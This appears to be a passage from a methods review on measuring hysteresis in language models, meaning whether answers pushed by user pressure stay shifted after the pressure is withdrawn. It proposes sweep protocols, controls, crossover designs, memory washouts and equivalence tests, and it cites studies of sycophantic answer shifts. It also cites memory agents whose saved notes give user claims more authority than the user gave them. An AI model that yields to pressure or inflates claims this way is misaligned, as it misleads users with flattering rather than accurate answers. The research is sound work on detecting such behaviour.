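change to the next turn = a + b × present level

If b is negative, high levels tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. The expected change is zero when the level equals −a/b, which they interpret as an equilibrium. For Llama-3.1-8B in the rewriting test, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the estimated equilibrium was 20.4.

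This seems to contradict the account of models trapped by their history, but the refusal chain also has a pull back to a stable level. Subtracting p from both sides of its equation gives:

change in p = 0.33 − 0.43 × p

Here b is −0.43 and the equilibrium is 0.77. In both models, a fraction 1 + b of a deviation remains at the next turn. "Persistence" describes how much of the deviation remains and "restoring force" describes how much disappears, so both accounts can be true of the same conversation.

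However, a negative b does not by itself show that something pulls the model back. Suppose the true divergence is always 15, but each measurement includes an independent random error. The next measurement is expected to be 15 regardless of the current one, so the expected change is −3 after a measurement of 18 and +3 after a measurement of 12. The regression therefore gives b = −1 even though the true divergence never changed.

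Without reminders, Dongre and colleagues report slopes close to this value for GPT-4.1 (−0.96) and Llama-3.1-70B (−1.05), and a slope of −1.43 for Llama-3.1-8B. These estimates are imprecise because a rewriting conversation has eight turns and therefore only seven changes. With reminders of the original instructions, Llama-3.1-8B's slope was −2.44. Taken literally, this means that every deviation reverses direction and grows by 44% at the next turn, which would make the equilibrium unstable.

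Even steady deterioration can produce a negative slope. Suppose the true divergence rises at every turn by half the standard deviation of the measurement error. Over seven changes, the regression would typically give b of about −0.5 and falsely imply a finite equilibrium, even though the true level keeps rising. To rule this out, researchers have to estimate the trend over time separately and measure the error by repeating the same turn.

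The measured levels are better evidence that the divergence didn't grow uncontrollably in these short conversations. But the reference model, GPT-4.1, receives the same growing history as the tested model. If both drift in the same direction, the divergence between them stays flat. The divergence also measures only distance, so an answer can change completely while remaining equally far from GPT-4.1's. The tested model's answers can therefore change greatly from the clean baseline while the divergence stays stable.

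Reminders of the user's goal usually helped. In the customer simulations, they reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised another model's ratings of the replies from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. But in the rewriting test, the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7. A reminder also adds a new influence towards the original goal, so it can show that the model can be steered back, but not that it would return by itself.

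### Taking the influence away

A before-and-after shift is hysteresis only if it persists after its cause is removed, however large the shift or long the conversation. Geng and colleagues asked for the second opinion immediately after the debate or reading, when the arguments were still in the transcript and nobody had withdrawn them. This is like measuring a magnet while the external field is still on. They note that they didn't test how long the shifts last.

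*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) comes closer to a withdrawal test. A simulated conversation begins with superficial remarks, becomes more personal until turn 7, then returns to superficial remarks for four turns. The comparison conversation has the same number of turns but stays superficial throughout, so both end with the same kind of message. This design measures something like the residual gap, with personal disclosure in place of pressure.

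The study compared the conversations on several combinations of benchmark, model and behavioural measure. It found a difference in 38 combinations at turn 7, and 30 of those still showed one at turn 11. The differences shrank over those four turns, and the study didn't measure later turns, so they may have been fading slowly instead of lasting.

Some of this persistence may also be appropriate. When a user describes a bereavement and then returns to small talk, a considerate reply may still take the bereavement into account, because the less personal tone of the later messages doesn't retract what the user said earlier.

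## Designing a test that can detect hysteresis

Existing experiments each supply part of a test for hysteresis. Shnaidman withdraws the pressure but never lowers it step by step or reverses it, and most studies of long conversations follow a model's answers without removing the influence that changed them. A researcher with one open-weight model and a few hundred multiple-choice questions could combine these parts in one protocol.

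### The gap and the standard

The main quantity is a residual gap with a stricter baseline than usual:

gap = p(pushed answer, after pressure has risen and fallen to zero) − p(pushed answer, at the same turn, without any pressure)

Both conversations have the same number of turns and about the same number of words, so length alone can't produce a gap. Before the first run, the researcher should write down which answer the user will push, when to take the final measurement, and how large a gap would matter.

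A gap of zero is a reasonable standard once the user says they have no view, but the right standard halfway down is less clear. A user who was certain and is now hesitant has probably found a reason for doubt, so a sensible listener might trust the answer they are pushing less on the way down than at the same level on the way up. One remedy is to say in the system prompt that the user's opinions are drawn at random and carry no information about the answer. The two branches should then match at every level, although the conversation becomes less natural. Running the test with and without this statement would show how much it matters.

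### Choosing questions and messages

A short pilot shows which questions can register a change. Kang's saturation threshold of 0.99 works here too. A question that stays at 0.999 throughout can't be used to detect hysteresis, but one that jumps from 0.001 to 0.999 is still useful because it may jump back at a different input level, like a Preisach switch.

The test should keep some questions that the model answers confidently at first. In the three models that Huang and Zhang found most responsive to an opposing opinion, about half of the total effect came from stories on which all 21 initial answers had agreed. Agreement across 21 answers is also weaker evidence of certainty than it seems, since a model that gives the other answer 13% of the time has about a 5% chance of never giving it in 21 attempts. The researcher should therefore report confident and divided questions separately, and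 measure the baseline in new runs, because reusing the pilot runs would bring back regression to the mean.

The user needs one fixed sentence for each level of pressure:

| Level | The user's message |
|---|---|
| 0 | I have no view on the answer. |
| 1 | I suspect it is B. |
| 2 | I am fairly confident it is B. |
| 3 | I am certain it is B. |

Each level uses the same sentence in both directions, so the latest message is identical on the two branches and only the history differs. Shnaidman's messages would need editing because the request changes along with the confidence. The request is to reconsider carefully in the weak message and to answer accordingly in the stronger ones.

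### A worked sweep

In the first message, the user gives the question and its options and asks the model to wait. The user then goes through levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the researcher writes "Noted" as the model's reply each time. After each level, the researcher asks for the answer in a copy of the conversation, reads the probabilities and discards the copy. The researcher reverses the assignment of letters to options in half of the runs.

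With 100 questions, one sweep takes 700 read-outs for each assignment of letters. If the probabilities are not available, the researcher can instead take 20 samples from identical copies at each point, for a total of 14,000 short answers.

Suppose the pushed answer is wrong and has these average probabilities:

| Level | Rising | Falling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
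| 1 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

In a control conversation, the user sends seven level-0 messages, padded to the same length, and the pushed answer ends at 0.12. The residual gap is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so about a third of the rise from 0.12 to 0.95 remains after the user has dropped the claim.

To find the loop area, the researcher averages the differences at neighbouring levels and adds up the results:

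area = (0.30 + 0.45)/2 + (0.45 + 0.20)/2 + (0.20 + 0)/2 = 0.80

Dividing by the three steps gives 0.27, the average distance between the branches. This number depends on the convention of treating the steps as equal. Using probabilities also makes the loop look narrow near the top. At level 2 the branches are 0.20 apart, less than half the distance at level 1, but in log-odds the distance is 1.35 at level 2 and 1.95 at level 1.

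Now suppose the control ends at 0.38 instead of 0.12. The residual gap falls to 0.02, so a conversation without pressure ends in almost the same place. The loop area is still 0.80, because its formula compares late answers with early ones and doesn't include the control. A researcher who reported only the area would mistake drift for hysteresis.

Correcting the area requires a control at every level. For level 1, the user sends five level-0 messages and then the level-1 message, so the model reads it at the same turn as on the falling branch. For level 2, the user sends three level-0 messages, then a level-1 message and the level-2 message. If these late rises give 0.33 at level 1 and 0.71 at level 2, and the main control is 0.12, the differences from the falling branch at levels 0, 1 and 2 are 0.28, 0.42 and 0.19. The corrected area is then 0.75. If the late rises give 0.72 and 0.89 and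 the main control is 0.38, the corrected area is only 0.05.

### Starting high, waiting and pushing back

The gap could come from the gradual build-up or from the strongest claim, since the falling branch follows both. To separate them, the user can send three level-0 messages, jump to level 3, and then come down as before. The build-up added little if the pushed answer still ends near 0.40, but it mattered if the answer ends near 0.20. A version that also drops directly from level 3 to level 0 removes the weaker claims for B on the way down.

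To test whether the effect fades, the researcher can hold the conversation at each level by adding turns on an unrelated subject, and add the same turns to the control. A gap that fell from 0.28 with no added turns to 0.15 after four and 0.04 after sixteen would indicate that the effect fades. If the gap stayed near 0.28 throughout, that would show that the effect lasts at least sixteen turns.

The user names no answer in a withdrawal, so the test also needs counter-pressure, in which the user argues for the original answer in the same words and through the same levels. Suppose "I suspect it is A" lowers the probability of B from 0.40 to 0.20, and "I am fairly confident it is A" lowers it to 0.09. The amount of counter-pressure that restores the probability to 0.12 is then between those two messages. The user should then return to level 0 again. If the probability of B rises back to 0.35,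 the counter-pressure only masked the earlier effect. The control conversation needs the same counter-pressure, because arguing for A would lower the probability of B even without a history.

### Separating the user's pressure from the model's answers

In an ordinary chat, the model answers as the pressure changes, and its answers stay in the transcript. To separate their influence from that of the user's messages, the researcher runs each sequence of user messages with different text in the model's earlier turns. An invented set of results for the final question might look like this:

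| The model's earlier turns | Pressure applied and withdrawn | Never any pressure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answers, kept | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| "Noted" | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Always the pushed answer | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Always the original answer | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

When the researcher keeps the model's own answers, the gap of 0.48 is the total effect of the pressure, including its effect through those answers. The control for this row repeats the question at every turn without pressure, because being asked again can itself change an answer. When "Noted" replaces the model's answer in every turn, the gap of 0.28 comes from the user's messages alone. The remaining 0.20 depends on the model's earlier answers. The right-hand control column shows that, without any pressure, writing the pushed answer into the transcript as an earlier answer raises its final probability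 from 0.12 to 0.34.

When the model's answers stay in the conversation, the history varies randomly between runs. If B has a probability of 0.30 at level 1, some conversations continue after B and others after A. Twenty final answers sampled from one conversation all share the same earlier answers, so the researcher needs twenty complete conversations. With an open-weight model and two options, the researcher can also follow every branch, as Kang does for pairs of questions. Six earlier answers make 64 possible histories, and the researcher weights each by its probability.

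The choice of replacement text can affect the result. Huang and Zhang found that swapping a model's usual verdict for another of its own replies on the same side changed almost nothing, so the exact wording of a real answer may matter little. But text that claimed careful deliberation without giving an argument provided much of the same protection against pressure as a real justification, so a placeholder such as "I have considered this carefully" is not neutral. For long answers, the researcher could use one-sentence summaries, as in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, but a summary that states the chosen option keeps part of the influence the test is meant to remove.

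### Free-text answers, judges and reasoning

Multiple-choice letters are easy to score, but models usually answer users in prose. If another language model judges the prose, the researcher has to check that the earlier pressure changed the answer and not just the judge's rating of it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reviews evidence that social cues affect judges, and measures changes in a revised answer separately from changes in the judge's rating.

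The simplest protection is to show the judge only the question and the final answer, without saying which conversation the answer came from. The final question therefore has to make sense by itself. The judge in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) rules only on the final turn by default and cites text from it so that a person can check the verdict.

If the judge needs the history, the researcher can measure how the history affects its judgments by showing it the same final answer after the pressured history and after the neutral one. Suppose the judge marks the answer as endorsing B in 30% of cases after the pressured history and 20% after the neutral one. Because the answer is the same, the ten-point difference must come from the judge. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that a judge's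 bias cancels in a comparison only if it is the same on both sides. A judge that sees the pressure in only one condition doesn't meet this requirement.

Whether the model reasons before answering also affects the measurement. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, part of it subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share increased, but the same model showed no shift with reasoning on, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. The shift came from training rather than conversation, but a sweep run only with reasoning on could miss an effect in the same way. If the model has both modes, the researcher should run the sweep in each.

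### Crossover trials and washout

Medical researchers face the same problem in *crossover trials*, where each patient receives several treatments in turn. In the simplest version, half of the patients get treatment A and then B, and the other half get B and then A. Each patient serves as their own control, so according to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, such a trial can in theory match the precision of an ordinary one with half as many people. But if a drug is still working when the patient switches to a placebo, the placebo appears effective. A conversation that covers several questions in turn has a similar weakness, because pressure on an earlier question may affect the supposedly clean baseline for the next one and make the measured gap too small.

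Trials usually deal with carryover through a *washout*, a period without treatment. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* explains that researchers choose its length on scientific grounds, such as the drug's half-life. *Short-term effects of etifoxine on human gut microbiome in healthy men* describes a trial in which 36 men took two drugs and a placebo for five days each, with nine-day washouts in between.

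That trial also used a *Williams design*, a set of orders in which each treatment directly follows every other treatment equally often. For the four levels of pressure, four conversations are enough:

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each level of pressure occurs once at every turn and once directly after every other level, so the researcher can separate the effect of the previous level from the effect of position in the conversation. *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* uses the same kind of design to order the sentences that people rate. Jiang and Chinchilli (2026), in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*, call such a design balanced, and strongly balanced if each treatment also follows itself equally often.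 Repeating the last level of each conversation makes the design strongly balanced and lets the researcher measure what applying the same pressure a second time adds.

This kind of balance covers only *first-order* carryover, the effect of the immediately preceding treatment. In conversation 4, level 1 comes directly after level 2, but the user was certain two turns before that. If the model responds to the strongest claim so far, an analysis based only on the previous level will attribute the effect to the wrong message. A Williams design is useful for comparing several kinds of pressure, but it can't replace the sweep.

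A fresh conversation is a perfect washout for a model with fixed weights and no stored memory, but not for an assistant that keeps notes on its users. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models, including GPT-6-Sol, in two agent systems that keep such notes. A user made a claim in one chat, and the agent then answered three neutral questions in a new chat with no access to the old one. The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not.

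The agents decided what to save, so part of this difference may come from the kinds of claim they saved. Mao and colleagues also strongly instructed one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save claims, and its reliance on the claims fell to the level of runs without a saved note. This is better evidence that the influence comes through the notes. In 38.8% of runs, the agent's saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had, so an effect could grow between conversations. A valid washout therefore requires resetting the agent's notes as well as opening a new chat. Mao and colleagues start each run from a saved clean copy of the agent's files and discard the files afterwards.

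### Checking the test on known cases

Before interpreting a gap, the researcher should check that the test finds no effect when none exists. Kaplan calls this a *null test* and compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model. For a sweep, this means running the neutral control twice and treating one set of runs as if it had followed pressure. The gap between the two sets should be zero within its margin of error.

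A second check uses an effect of known size. Kaplan creates one by varying the share of harmful advice in the training data. In a conversation experiment, it is enough to replace a random 20% of the final answers in neutral runs with B. If B has a probability of 0.12 in those runs, the replacement raises it to 0.12 + 0.20 × 0.88 = 0.296, so the analysis should report a gap of about 0.18.

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, the study that added a mood variable to an agent, shows why these checks matter. A program stores the mood outside the 7-billion-parameter language model. After each turn, a word-list program estimates how positive the conversation sounds, an equation updates the mood, and the prompt for the next turn includes the result. The 25-turn conversation turns hostile at turn 6 and friendly at turn 14. The mood follows these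 rules:

new speed = m × old speed + (1 − m) × (estimate − mood)

new mood = mood + new speed

The momentum, *m*, determines how strongly the mood continues in its current direction. The loop area was 4.36 with a momentum of 0, 6.85 with 0.8 and 21.19 with 0.95. The study concludes that inertia increases hysteresis, but the equation guarantees inertia whatever the language model does. Suppose no language model is involved, and the estimate is −1 for eight hostile turns and +1 for the friendly turns that follow. The mood then becomes positive only after the seventh friendly turn if *m* is 0.95, compared with the first if *m* is 0.

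Even the area of 4.36 is not good evidence of lasting memory. With no momentum, the mood equals the latest estimate. The study calculates the area over turns instead of levels of pressure, so even a mood that only copies the conversation can form a loop. If the estimates are 0, −1 and −2 on the way down and then +1 and +2, the method subtracts the first three estimates (0, −1, −2) from the last three (−2, +1, +2) and gets an area of 4.

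The comparison agent without a stored mood has an area of zero "by construction", so it doesn't work as a null test. The five runs per condition had almost identical areas, but this only confirms that the equation gives nearly the same result each time. The study shows that a designer can add inertia to an agent. To find out whether the language model itself has hysteresis, a researcher would have to measure its answers without the stored mood, at matched levels of hostility.

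### How many questions and how many runs

The answers to one question are more alike than answers to different questions, so a thousand samples from ten questions are not a thousand independent observations. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) splits each score into a part that belongs to the question and a part that varies between runs. For the average gap, this gives:

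standard error = √[ (variance between questions + variance between runs / runs per question) / number of questions ]

Shnaidman's results show how large the first part can be. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, the average gap over 500 questions was 0.262 (95% confidence interval 0.222 to 0.302). This implies a standard deviation of about 0.46 between questions, much larger than the average gap.

If the questions in the worked sweep vary as much, 100 questions with 20 samples each at every stage give a standard error of about 0.047. Increasing the samples to 200 per question lowers it only to 0.046, while increasing the questions to 400 halves it. Treating the 2,000 samples at each stage as independent would give 0.013, which is far too small. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, avoids this mistake by resampling whole questions with all their answers. If a test includes several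 wordings of one question, those should be resampled together too, as Kaplan does with each question and its six paraphrases.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing differences question by question and using token probabilities when available, because both reduce the error. It advises against changing the temperature to reduce the error.

Adding questions doesn't show whether a result holds for other wrong answers or other models. Shnaidman pushed only one randomly drawn wrong answer per question, so the published intervals don't show how much the gaps would change with other wrong answers. Drawing a new wrong answer for each repetition would measure that variation. Generalising to other models requires testing more models. When Shnaidman resampled the five model-benchmark pairs used to study the removal of messages, the interval around the average gap of 0.462 ran from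 0.308 to 0.617, even though each pair had 500 questions.

### Showing that an answer has returned

A gap that doesn't differ significantly from zero is not evidence of recovery, because a small study can miss a real gap. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. To support either claim, a researcher chooses a margin in advance and runs an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than the margin. At the usual 5% level, the test succeeds if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

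The two kinds of test can lead to different conclusions from the same data. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares listeners' ratings of two systems on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.002 to 0.229. The interval excludes zero, so the ratings probably differ, but it falls within the margin, so the difference is too small to matter by the chosen standard.

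In the version of the worked sweep where the control is 0.38, the gap is 0.02. With a standard error of 0.047, the 90% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.10. A researcher who had chosen a margin of 0.05 could not tell whether the answer had returned. The whole interval would fit inside the margin with about 680 questions, if the gap stayed at 0.02 and the questions varied as much as before.

Shnaidman's strict rule uses a margin of 0.025 but checks only whether the average gap falls inside it. Gemma-2-9B on TruthfulQA, the only pair that clearly meets the rule after a reset request, has a gap of 0.009. Shnaidman's published interval implies a 90% interval from about −0.012 to 0.030, so even this pair would narrowly fail an equivalence test. That failure would show only that 500 questions were too few to rule out a gap slightly larger than 0.025, not that the earlier pressure still had an effect.

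Choosing a margin is partly a judgment about which effects matter, but the margin should be no smaller than the differences that the null test produces. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin that the data support, about 0.030 for Gemma-2-9B, so that readers can apply their own standard. A margin applies only to the average gap, so the researcher should also count how many individual answers changed and compare that number with how many changed between two runs of the neutral control.
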